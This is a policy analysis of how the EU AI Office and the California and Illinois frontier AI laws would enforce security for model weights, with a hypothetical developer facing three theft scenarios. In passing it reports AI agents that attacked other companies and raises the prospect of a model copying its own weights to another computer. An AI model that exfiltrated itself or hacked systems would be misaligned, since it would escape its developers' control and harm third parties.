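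No harmonised standard for the security of general-purpose models appears to exist yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the act, calls for more work on standards, but for products that contain high-risk AI. A committee that wrote a standard for models would have to decide which attackers developers must withstand. If it named them, its answer would matter more in practice than the Code's, because developers may rely on the Code only until such a standard appears.

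### Talks and requests for information

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where those talks aren't sufficient. The Office had held such talks for a year before its formal powers began, and most of the relevant providers had signed the Code. The formal powers don't yet reach every model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

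The first formal power is to request information. Under Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the Commission may ask for the documents a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. For the security of weights, this could include the list of employees with access, an inventory of backups, and the full results of every simulated attack. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request.

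A legal commentary on Mondaq reports that the first requests, in August 2026, covered security, and that a request must state its purpose and deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. A developer with excellent defences can therefore still be fined for describing them wrongly. A request can obtain only what the developer has recorded or can report, so a truthful answer won't mention a backup that nobody at the company knows about.

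### Evaluations by the Office and its experts

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office may conduct its own evaluation after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so to check whether a provider complies with the act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a "qualified alert" under Article 90 from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

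Only the compliance ground requires the Office to have found the documents insufficient first. An alert about badly protected weights could therefore lead straight to an evaluation, as long as the panel could explain why a theft would create a risk at EU level. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information, if the panel gives good reasons. Companies that build products on somebody else's model have a separate right to complain to the Office about that model's provider.

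The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed procedure, requires the Commission to consider any ownership, management or staff the expert shares with the provider, and any contracts the expert has had with providers during at least the previous 12 months. The Commission may pick experts through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. The provider may object that an expert is unqualified or not independent, but it doesn't choose the expert, whereas in Illinois the developer hires its own auditor.

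Attackers could also target these experts. The regulation requires them to keep appropriate security protocols throughout their appointment, and the Commission must check for these beforehand. The Commission may also order the provider to disable logs that could record the Commission's access to the model, as far as an honest evaluation requires. This keeps the developer from learning what the evaluators are testing, but it could also prevent the developer's security team from monitoring the systems that hold the weights. The Commission would be wise to use this power sparingly on those systems.

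### Whether an evaluation reaches the building

Article 92 lets the Commission request access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" through technical means, including source code. This wording suits an evaluation of what a model can do, but an evaluator judging whether someone could steal the weights may need to see the storage network, login system, backups, doors and guards.

The European Commission's implementing regulation widened the scope of access, which may now include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially hinders the evaluation. Under this wording, the Office could probably demand a login to the hosting systems and examine their protections for the weights. It is less clear whether "the infrastructure used for hosting"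 covers an archive copy in another data centre or the laptops of the engineers who can reach it.

Neither text mentions entering premises, though the EU's legislators gave the Office that power in July 2026 for certain AI systems, the products built on models. The new Article 75a, in the text on EUR-Lex, applies to systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with some exceptions, and to systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

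| Power | Over models (Articles 91 and 92) | Over AI systems in the Office's charge (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes |
| Technical access | Yes, including weights and hosting infrastructure | Yes |
| Enter business premises | Not mentioned | Yes, within the EU |
| Question staff during a visit | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Seal rooms and records | Not mentioned | Yes |

A court would probably hesitate to read a power to enter private property into Article 92, which doesn't mention one, especially when legislators spelled out that power and its safeguards for AI systems. The best argument for a right of entry is that Article 55 requires adequate protection for a model's "physical infrastructure", Article 92 allows evaluations to check compliance with the act, and officials can't fully check a building they aren't allowed to enter. But they can check a good deal from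 plans, entry logs and outside reviews, all of which Article 91 lets them demand.

The Office might be able to inspect a developer's security indirectly, through its chatbot. If the same company made the chatbot and trained the underlying model, the chatbot is usually an AI system that the Office supervises, so officials could inspect the company's premises over it. Article 75a allows the Office to use what it collects for the purpose of "this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act, not just the rules on systems. Evidence of badly stored weights might therefore be usable in a case about the model. But the Office must tell the company the subject and purpose of an inspection, and searching the weight storage during an inspection about a chatbot would invite a legal challenge. The power also applies only within the EU, so it wouldn't cover servers in the United States.

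A developer can always invite officials in. The Office has no obvious power to fine a developer that refuses to do so, but it could treat the refusal as a reason to demand more documents.

### Orders, recalls and binding promises

If the Office finds weak security, the Commission can ask the developer for changes under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act. That article lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. Oddly, it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the security duty.

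To require better protection for weights, the Commission would instead rely on its power to request measures against a systemic risk. That power applies only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of such a risk at EU level. Documents alone wouldn't be enough. The Office may therefore need an evaluation both to find a weakness and to have it fixed, so the limits of an evaluation could hinder both.

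The Commission may also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This would be a powerful threat, but it would improve security only by making the developer want to fix its defences and return to the European market. A model withdrawn from that market stays on the developer's servers, where its weights are as easy to steal as before.

Developers can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A commitment such as "By June, no single employee will be able to copy the weights" would be easier to enforce than a requirement for "adequate" security, and the developer's engineers would have helped to write it. As in American settlements, the terms would reflect bargaining as well as judgment. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the developer has broken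 a commitment or given misleading information, or if the model's risks have changed significantly.

The European Commission's implementing regulation lets it take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without a prior evaluation. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. A developer could object that the AI Act directed the Commission to write procedural rules, not to create new powers. The Commission would presumably answer that Article 93 of the act already lets it restrict a model.

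### Fines and the question of negligence

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

A developer can be fined for breaking the act's security duty even if it received no earlier order and nothing was stolen. It can also be fined for refusing a request for information, ignoring a measure under Article 93 or denying access for an evaluation. The amount depends on how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

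A provider can be fined only if it acted "intentionally or negligently", so inadequate security alone isn't enough. Suppose thieves use a software flaw that nobody else knew about. The Office might conclude that the developer should have had a second barrier behind the flawed software. Unless it can also show that a careful company would have built one, the developer owes nothing. This test is close to the American standard of reasonable care, and the Commission would need similar evidence to apply it.

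### The provider's defence

Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow the provider to respond. The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply may run to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. That is a short time to defend a whole company's security, though the Commission can extend the deadline for good reason.

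The provider may also see the Commission's file. If the Commission argues that other developers protect their weights better, the file may describe those rivals' defences. The Commission therefore shows the unredacted documents only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not share them with the provider. In exceptional cases it may withhold a document even from them. SB 1047 would have had courts compare developers in much the same way, but it set no such rules on who could read the evidence.

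The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day the infringement ends if it was continuing. If a developer left its storage badly protected from 2026 to 2029, the five years would begin in 2029. A request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, normally up to a maximum of ten years in total. These rules help with thefts of weights, which may take years to discover.

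### The Court of Justice

A provider can challenge the Commission's decisions before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what "adequate" means. The case would normally start in the General Court, the lower of its two courts. Article 101 gives the Court "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so a developer that appeals a fine could have it cancelled, reduced or increased.

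EU judges decide for themselves what a legal term means, but they are usually more reluctant to overrule officials on complicated technical assessments. They might rule, for example, that "adequate" protection must take account of state-backed thieves whenever such thieves would want the model. They would be less likely to judge for themselves whether a particular network could keep those thieves out, and would probably ask instead whether the Commission had examined the relevant evidence carefully and explained its conclusion.

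No court has yet interpreted the word "adequate" in Article 55, and the first judgment may not clarify it much. The Court could annul a fine because the Commission withheld an important document, or because the developer wasn't negligent, without deciding what "adequate" means.

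## Does the AI Office have the people and the access to judge?

The AI Office seems better prepared to test what a model can do than to judge whether someone could steal it. It began using its formal powers within four weeks of getting them, and about ten developers have had to explain how they protect their models. But published figures don't show how many of its staff know how to defend a network against spies, and its plans for hands-on work are about the models themselves. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no finding on whether any developer's security was adequate.

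### The requests of August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set went to developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described what these developers had to explain:

- their cybersecurity and physical protections, including measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model;
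- the access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do about those evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The first item is directly about the security of weights. American enforcers began asking about security after AI agents had attacked other companies, and they asked mainly about those attacks. The Office also acted after the summer's incidents, but it asked about theft without waiting for a theft to happen. The item's mention of theft by AI systems could cover a developer's own model copying itself to another computer, or an agent sent in by an outsider.

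Accounts differ on the date of the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that companies had already received them. The 29th was a Saturday, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) says Virkkunen published a LinkedIn post about enforcement that weekend, so Mondaq's date is probably that of her post.

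They also differ on how many companies had to answer questions about security. A Commission spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and training. Mondaq and Nemko Digital say the more than 30 received a separate set of requests about copyright. In October, Virkkunen said about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright and training data, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The spokesman was probably counting both groups, which add up to roughly 30. By Virkkunen's figures, only about a third of the companies had to explain their security.

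The Commission at first refused to name the companies that had received binding requests. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received them (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026, citing the news agency dpa). She had said earlier that the Office left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily and that the Office judged the documents insufficient, but Constantin's outlet had not verified the report. If Virkkunen's explanation and the Euronews report are both right, a developer that received no request may have already satisfied the Office, but outsiders can't tell which developers those are.

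### What the Office learned

Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that by 9 November every company had replied and the Office was analysing the answers. Three days earlier, the Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. These questions appear to be the last step the Commission had made public by early December.

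By November, the Office had probably not opened formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possible later step that month. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the EU as already "investigating" the two companies in October, which is true in the ordinary sense of the word.

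She also admitted that the Commission lacked complete information. Companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but the Commission had learned of some through the press, and she thought that developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Officials had given a more reassuring account on 31 July, when they told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public (ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026)). Both accounts can be true if they concern different incidents.

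The gap in reporting matters even more for stolen weights, because a quiet theft has no outside victim to complain to the press. The Office is unlikely to learn of the theft unless the developer notices and reports it.

The Office has one other source inside the companies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel through which people who work with a provider can report suspected violations. An engineer who knows of an unprotected backup could report it there, even if her employer didn't mention it in its reply to the Office.

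### Models that are still in testing

Lawyers have questioned whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official answered that the Office won't apply the rules during testing, but that the act does apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading of the act will cause the first legal clashes with the companies.

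The dispute could matter a good deal for theft, because a developer's newest model is often the one most worth stealing, and its weights may sit on the developer's servers for months before release. If the exemption covers that period, the duty to provide adequate security may not apply to those weights until it ends. On the official's reasoning, the act might begin to apply once a thief used the stolen copy in a way that affected the European market, which would be too late to protect the weights.

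The Office has two ways to narrow this gap. First, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, which includes objectives for protecting unreleased weights, so the Office can at least ask whether they keep to it. Second, a developer probably stores its released and unreleased models in much the same way, so an official who examines how a released model is protected would learn most of how the next one is protected.

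### Staff and advisers

In a parliamentary answer before the AI Office's formal powers began, Virkkunen said it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The majority had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", as quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

If the majority means most of the safety unit, at least 21 people there have technical backgrounds, but the answer doesn't give the number who know security. Because security is a broad field, even those who do could include people who measure how well a model finds software flaws but have never defended a network against intruders.

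If the unit's forty people did nothing but review security at about ten developers, there would be four for each. Four capable people could read one developer's security records closely, but they would struggle to test its claims without outside help. The unit also has to deal with incident reports, the documents that signatories of the Code submit, and models' other dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than twice as many technical staff.

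The Office has added a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. The European Commission says he is known for his work on the safety, verification and control of systems that use AI. His tasks cover the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, including how to test and evaluate them. His experience is valuable for judging whether a model behaves as intended, but much less so for judging whether an intelligence service could get into a data centre through bribery.

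The scientific panel has more people to draw on. Its 60 independent experts serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and most work at universities. The European Commission names eight fields among their areas of expertise, including "provider cybersecurity", the security of the companies that make the models. It lists "cyber offence risks" separately, which suggests that whoever chose the experts understood the difference between a model's ability to hack and its developer's own security. One member, Miles Brundage, is the first author of the study that proposed the four assurance levels for AI audits.

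But the panel is an advisory body whose members have other jobs. An alert needs a simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and an information request needs authorisation from at least a third of the members, which would be 20 people. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The special meeting that Virkkunen called on 9 October dealt with loss of control over models, how well people can monitor them, and AI systems that improve themselves. Those were reasonable priorities after the summer, but the stated subjects didn't include theft of weights.

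The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, can supply some of what the AI Office lacks. It supports the Office's parent department in the Commission, including that department's cybersecurity unit. ENISA's staff are more likely than AI researchers to know how state-backed intruders behave. It is unclear how much of their time the Office can claim, since ENISA has its own work across the EU.

### Access to models before August 2026

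In the first year after the duties on general-purpose models took effect, the Office planned to help providers comply, especially those that followed the Code (EUbusiness). It had no power to demand access then, and events in the spring of 2026 showed how much it depended on what developers chose to offer.

In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, the model that had set off a wider debate on AI and cybersecurity. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said those talks had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he avoided a question about whether the Commission had asked for access. By then the UK institute had already tested Mythos directly, although it has no legal power to demand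 a model. Evaluators' skill and developers' trust in them seem to have mattered more that spring than legal powers.

OpenAI may have made its offer partly out of self-interest. The company presented it as part of a wider plan to share defensive tools with Europe, a month after the Commission had said that ChatGPT should count as a large online search engine and face stricter regulation as a result (iTnews). A regulator that relies on offers of access has to accept them from companies that want its goodwill, and the more it needs the access, the harder it will find them to refuse.

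Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA, but a government order can prevent a developer from honoring such an offer. In June, Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order. Virkkunen replied that Europe was an economic opportunity, "not a security risk" (The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026)).

Critics concluded that the EU had a law and an office but no way to gain access to the developers. When the Commission presented a plan on AI and cybersecurity in July, Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, described it as mostly recommendations that relied on negotiated access to American models. Virkkunen defended the Commission's response as "immediate" and pointed to its work with member states, AI developers, industry and international partners (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by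 Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). In her earlier parliamentary answer, she had said that information and, where necessary, access to models would become compulsory in August.

The critics were right about the spring. Their case about access to documents has been weaker since August, because all the companies replied to the formal requests. The Commission has yet to show that it can get access to models. It can now fine a developer that refuses an evaluation, but if a US order forbade sharing a model with foreign governments, the developer would have to disobey one government or the other. The Office could respond by keeping the model out of Europe, but that wouldn't help it find out how well the developer protects the weights.

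### Testing a model and inspecting its defences

The only access the Commission discussed that spring was to models. By questioning Mythos, an official may learn that it finds software flaws faster than most professionals, but she won't learn who can copy its weights.

| | Testing a model's abilities | Inspecting a developer's defences |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could the model help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen? | Could someone copy the weights? |
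| What the Office needs | Use of the model, computing power, suitable tests | Network plans, access lists, results of simulated attacks, ideally a visit |
| Who can do it | AI evaluators, with specialists in each danger | Professional network attackers, people who have run secure data centres, counter-intelligence officers |
| Preparation made public | Secure test environments, a lead adviser on testing, guidance on outside evaluation | Written questions to about ten developers, one of the panel's eight named fields |

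The staff with cybersecurity backgrounds could work on either task, but the rest of the evidence suggests that the Office is preparing mainly for the first. Along with the August requests, it sent companies guidance on how outside evaluation should work. Virkkunen told TVN24 and other outlets that it did so because the models had become so advanced that judging them took great expertise and enough time. The Commission is also building secure environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to the German trade site etailment, citing Heise. A spokesman said the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, but did not say which models it would test.

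This work also helps with the second task, because a model's abilities affect who would want to steal it. They may also change what thieves can do. Virkkunen noted that a major software vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while advanced AI can produce attacks in minutes or hours for a fraction of what human experts cost. If so, criminal gangs may now be able to use some methods that RAND attributed only to states in 2024, and protection that was adequate against criminals then might no longer be enough.

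The Office has so far relied on developers' written answers about the defences themselves. A developer might reply that it hired attackers twice last year and they never reached the model's weights. An experienced reader would ask what access the attackers started with, how long they had, and whether they were allowed to try the archive copy in another data centre, while an inexperienced one might record a good result. The Office can ask follow-up questions, so the quality of its judgment depends heavily on whether someone there knows which ones to ask.

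The AI Office does have one advantage over a visiting auditor, who sees a single company. It can compare about ten developers' answers to similar questions. If nine limit how fast data can leave their weight storage and the tenth doesn't mention it, even an inexperienced reader can see what to ask the tenth about. The comparison is less useful for finding a weakness that all ten share.

### The risk of holding the files

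A thief could also use those ten sets of answers to find the weakest developer and perhaps a way to break in. If the Office demands more detail so that it can judge better, its files become more useful to a thief.

The Commission's systems came under attack while the replies were under review or still arriving. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reported that the Commission detected a campaign on 22 October, confirmed it four days later and took several applications offline as a precaution. On 19 November Regnier called it an "AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool, which he would not name. Politico reported that the EU's cyber response team, CERT-EU, had detected the attackers using ARTEX, a program that uses AI to look for weaknesses in computer systems. CERT-EU had warned on 5 November of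 similar activity against other EU bodies.

Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence so far of a breach affecting Commission staff as a whole. He didn't say which services the attackers had hit, so the public can't tell whether the AI Office was among them. No public evidence suggests that anyone took developers' security files, and a cautious Office would keep them on a separate network. Still, the attackers used tools that anyone can download, and a state that wanted the files could use much better ones.

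The Commission told the public about the campaign only after Politico broke the story, four weeks after the Commission had detected it. Regnier said this was because protective measures have to stay out of view to be effective. Developers give much the same reason for redacting their security practices. The reason is good in both cases, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the defences work.

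The planned test environments could give attackers a second target. If evaluators use a model remotely on the developer's servers, the weights stay there. If the Commission runs the model on its own machines, it holds another copy of the weights and would need to protect that copy at least as well as it expects the developer to protect the original. The rules for evaluations allow the Commission to request the weights, but testing a model's abilities seldom requires having them. In May a Politico journalist asked what safeguards the Commission was preparing in case it gained access to models, and The Decoder reported that Regnier promised the necessary precautions without describing any.

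Remote testing makes it easier for the developer to watch the tests, though the Commission's power over logs helps limit this. Being watched also seems a smaller risk than keeping a second copy of the weights in Brussels.

It would be safer for the AI Office to read the most sensitive security records at the developer's offices and take away only its conclusions. It is unclear whether the Office can insist on entering those offices, but developers have a good reason to invite it in, because documents that stay there can't be stolen from the Commission.

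## Would the different bodies reach the same verdict on the same facts?

The different bodies probably wouldn't reach the same verdict. A developer that keeps a modest security promise has probably complied with the frontier AI laws of California and Illinois, yet the AI Office could still find its security inadequate, and a court could have done so under SB 1047. The verdicts depend largely on whether somebody has stolen the weights and whether the developer kept its promise. An invented example lets us change those two facts and keep the rest the same.

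### The invented developer

A hypothetical developer spent $500 million on computing power to train its newest model, which it hasn't released, and has a yearly turnover of $20 billion. In its framework, it promises protection against criminal groups and insiders, which is about SL3 on RAND's scale. The framework doesn't mention foreign intelligence services. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and submitted the same promise to the AI Office as its Security Goal.

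- Case A: Nobody steals anything, but a security firm that the developer hired concludes that a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights.
- Case B: Nobody gave such a warning. In May an intelligence service copies the weights of the unreleased model.
- Case C: The same theft happens, but the developer had also broken a promise. Its framework commits it to reviewing every quarter who can reach the weights, and it skipped the April review. The thieves used the account of an engineer who had changed teams in February and should have lost her access.

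In Cases A and B the developer has done everything its framework promises. The cases are set in 2029, so the Illinois duties are in force, and they treat SB 1047 as if Governor Newsom had signed it. New York is left out because the verdicts under its law would mostly be the same as under California's.

### Case A: a warning and no theft

Under SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an auditor would have asked whether the developer's protections were appropriate to the risks. The bill doesn't settle the answer, because its "sophisticated actors" could be criminal syndicates, which this developer could stop. The developer's silence about nation-states would still look bad, because they are the obvious example of such actors. The auditor would probably have recommended improvements and tried to avoid a flat finding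 of noncompliance.

The Attorney General could have learned of the weakness from the audit report, or by following up on the developer's annual statement of compliance, which had to describe the testing behind it and give contact details for any third party the developer relied on. But a developer that disliked the security firm's conclusion could have relied on someone else and left the firm out of the statement.

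The Attorney General could have used the firm's report to ask a court to order better protection. The developer couldn't have argued that it wasn't responsible for a thief's actions, because the bill's definition of critical harm included harm made possible by a developer's "storage" of a model. A fine was unlikely because, without a theft or other harm, the state would have had to show an imminent risk to public safety, and a finding that a spy service could copy the weights isn't enough to show that.

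Under current law, the attorneys general in California and Illinois would ask whether the developer published a framework, followed it and described it honestly. The developer did all three, which is nearly enough to decide the matter in its favour under the statutes. Neither official would see the security firm's report unless an employee passed it on or an investigator demanded it.

The report does limit what the developer can do and say afterwards. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), a framework must cover how the developer updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update. If this developer listed new evidence about attackers as a trigger, it would violate its framework by ignoring the report. And if it kept claiming that nobody could steal its weights, it could no longer say it had reasonable grounds for the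 claim.

The Illinois auditor would report that the developer had substantially complied. She might never see the security firm's report, because the Illinois General Assembly gave her access to materials "reasonably necessary" for a compliance audit. The developer could argue that she doesn't need the report to check whether it followed its framework, since the report is about attackers the framework doesn't cover.

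The AI Office would probably learn of the problem first. The European Commission's Code requires a Model Report to include available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. A signatory must also update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. It must then give the Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update. The unreleased model has no Model Report yet, but if the developer keeps its released models in the same storage, the finding belongs in the released models' reports.

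The Office would then ask whether the developer should have expected a state to try. The security firm showed only that a state could succeed. However, a signatory must estimate in its framework when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its current models, and a company that forecast a model able to help build biological weapons could hardly claim that no government would want it. Under the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often mean at least "the state of the art". That standard would help the developer unless one of its rivals could withstand a state, in which case it would count against the developer.

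The text leaves the answer open. The Commission would probably ask questions and then negotiate a commitment to improve. It could legally fine the developer even if nothing was stolen, and a fine becomes more plausible if the developer received the warning and did nothing, because the Commission must prove intent or negligence.

### Case B: a theft by an attacker the framework left out

No enforcer is likely to hear about the theft until the developer notices it. Under SB 1047, the developer would then have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General if the theft "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". A hostile government's theft of a leading model would normally meet that condition.

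California and Illinois would require no report, because the theft hurt nobody. If it had hurt someone, the report in Illinois would have gone to the attorney general as well as the emergency agency. Even the part of the framework on responding to "critical safety incidents" needn't deal with this theft, because that term also excludes thefts that hurt nobody.

The AI Office would probably get a report, since signatories of the Code promise to report serious incidents and a theft of weights by a foreign state is very likely one. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal points out that a report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing but doubts whether that principle will hold in practice, and a developer that fears a large fine may doubt it too.

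An SB 1047 court would have had to decide whether the protections were reasonable. The theft proves that a state could get in, but not that a careful developer would have kept it out. The developer followed its protocol, and its rivals' protocols might be no better. But its protocol ignored a kind of attacker that the bill expressly required developers to consider. If the court found the protections unreasonable, it could have imposed a fine for the theft, at least if a developer's own weights count as stolen "property". The bill's text doesn't settle whether the protections were reasonable or whether the weights count. The auditor would have faced the same question about the protections at the next yearly audit, this time knowing that an attack had succeeded.

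The attorneys general of California and Illinois would still have no broken promise to sue over. But the example assumes that the developer kept its promise, and a real official would have to check. If the intelligence service bribed an engineer, the thief was also an insider, and the framework promised protection against insiders. The official would want login records and interviews to see whether an ordinary disgruntled employee could have done the same. If so, the developer never had the protection it promised.

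The company could also violate the law through what it says after the theft. Suppose it discovers the theft in June, tells nobody, and in July assures customers that its most capable model has never left its servers. That is a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the company could not claim good faith because it knew about the theft. Keeping quiet would be safer under both state laws, which is an unfortunate incentive.

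The Illinois auditor's conclusion wouldn't change. She would still be comparing the developer's conduct with a framework that doesn't mention intelligence services.

The developer could make two arguments to the AI Office that it didn't have in Case A. First, the AI Act exempts research and testing, so the duty of adequate security may not yet have applied to these weights. Second, the Code lets signatories strengthen security in stages as a model becomes more capable. The second argument would be reasonable for a model in its first weeks of training but weak for a finished model awaiting release.

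The Office would have some evidence from before the theft. A Model Report on a released model must describe, in general terms, any new protections the developer intends for the models it plans over the next six months. Officials could compare that plan with what was in place in May. Even so, the investigation looks likely to be long, and its outcome uncertain.

### Case C: a theft and a broken promise

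The developer broke its framework by skipping the review, so the case is easy to make under the two state laws. The attorney general doesn't have to show that the lapse helped the thieves. Skipping the review would still be a violation if they had used an unrelated software flaw, although a court might treat it as less severe.

The attorneys general still have to find out about the missing April review. In Illinois the auditor could tell them, because this is the kind of gap that turns up when she samples records. She can hardly call the lapse immaterial if she audits after somebody has traced the theft to the engineer's account. But if the theft is still secret, she sees only that three of the four reviews were done, and may reasonably leave the gap out of her report.

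SB 1047 also required the developer to carry out its protocol "as written", so the auditor would have had to report the skipped review if she found it. A fine, though, would have required the violation to have caused the theft. Here, the engineer's account connects the skipped review to the theft. If the thieves had come in through a software flaw instead, the state would have had to argue, as in Case B, that the protections as a whole were unreasonable.

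The AI Office might treat the skipped review as less serious. The closest measure the Code lists is a check at least every six months. This developer checked in January and was due to check again in July, so it broke its own rule but not the Code's. But the Code also commits signatories to implement their own frameworks and to record any lapse, and the reasons for it, in an internal assessment. Its clause on notifying the Office mentions the framework and its updates but not that assessment, so officials might have to request it.

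The lapse would still hurt the developer, which could no longer argue that only a powerful state could have got in. A criminal who had bought the engineer's password could have used the same account. The Commission could more easily prove negligence, and a Californian judge could more easily have found the protections unreasonable.

### The highest possible penalties

The statutory formulas give these limits for the invented developer:

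- SB 1047, first violation: 10 percent of $500 million, or $50 million.
- SB 53: $1 million per violation.
- Illinois, first violation: $1 million.
- AI Act: 3 percent of $20 billion, or $600 million, since that is more than €15 million.

The developer takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes and $600 million in eleven days. The European limit is more than the developer spent on computing power for the model.

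These figures could change a good deal with the details of the case. SB 1047 based its fine on average cloud prices, so a developer that trained more cheaply in its own data centres would still have faced the higher figure. If the thieves took the model halfway through training, the computing power used by then might have been worth only $250 million, which would have reduced the maximum fine to $25 million. The AI Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year, which probably means the year before the decision. If the case took two years and turnover doubled in that time, the maximum fine would rise to $1.2 billion.

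In the states, the maximum penalty depends on how many violations a court counts. If the developer in Case C had also knowingly made a false claim that it was following its framework, a court could count that as a second violation. The maximum would then be $2 million in California and, if the court treated the false claim as a "subsequent" violation, $4 million in Illinois.

These limits don't show what the developer would pay, because they are set for the worst violations. The European Commission and the courts in California and Illinois must match the amount to the seriousness of the violation, and the Court of Justice can change a European fine. There are no past fines for comparable security failures to use as a guide.

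A limit can matter even when a fine is unlikely. If the AI Office had a one in ten chance of fining the developer in Case B, and the fine were a tenth of the limit, the developer's average loss would be $6 million. That is six times the most California could charge for one violation, even if that penalty were certain. The odds are made up, but the example shows that one has to discount the European limit heavily before the state penalties outweigh it.

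A developer could lose more than these limits. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages and legal costs. An order to keep a model off the European market could easily cost a developer more than $600 million.

### The verdicts side by side

"Settled" below means that the text of the law decides the point, and "open" means that somebody would have to exercise judgment.

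| Body | Case A: warning, no theft | Case B: theft, promise kept | Case C: theft, promise broken | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 auditor | Open: probably recommends improvements | Open: same question at the next audit | Settled: must report the lapse if found | None of its own |
| SB 1047 Attorney General and court | Open: court order possible, fine unlikely | Open: fine if protections were unreasonable | Violation settled; fine if the lapse caused the theft | $50 million |
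| California attorney general (SB 53) | Nearly settled: no violation | Nearly settled: no violation | Settled: violation | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois attorney general | Nearly settled: no violation | Nearly settled: no violation | Settled: violation | $1 million |
| Illinois auditor | Settled: reports compliance | Settled: reports compliance | Open: is the lapse "material"? | None of its own |
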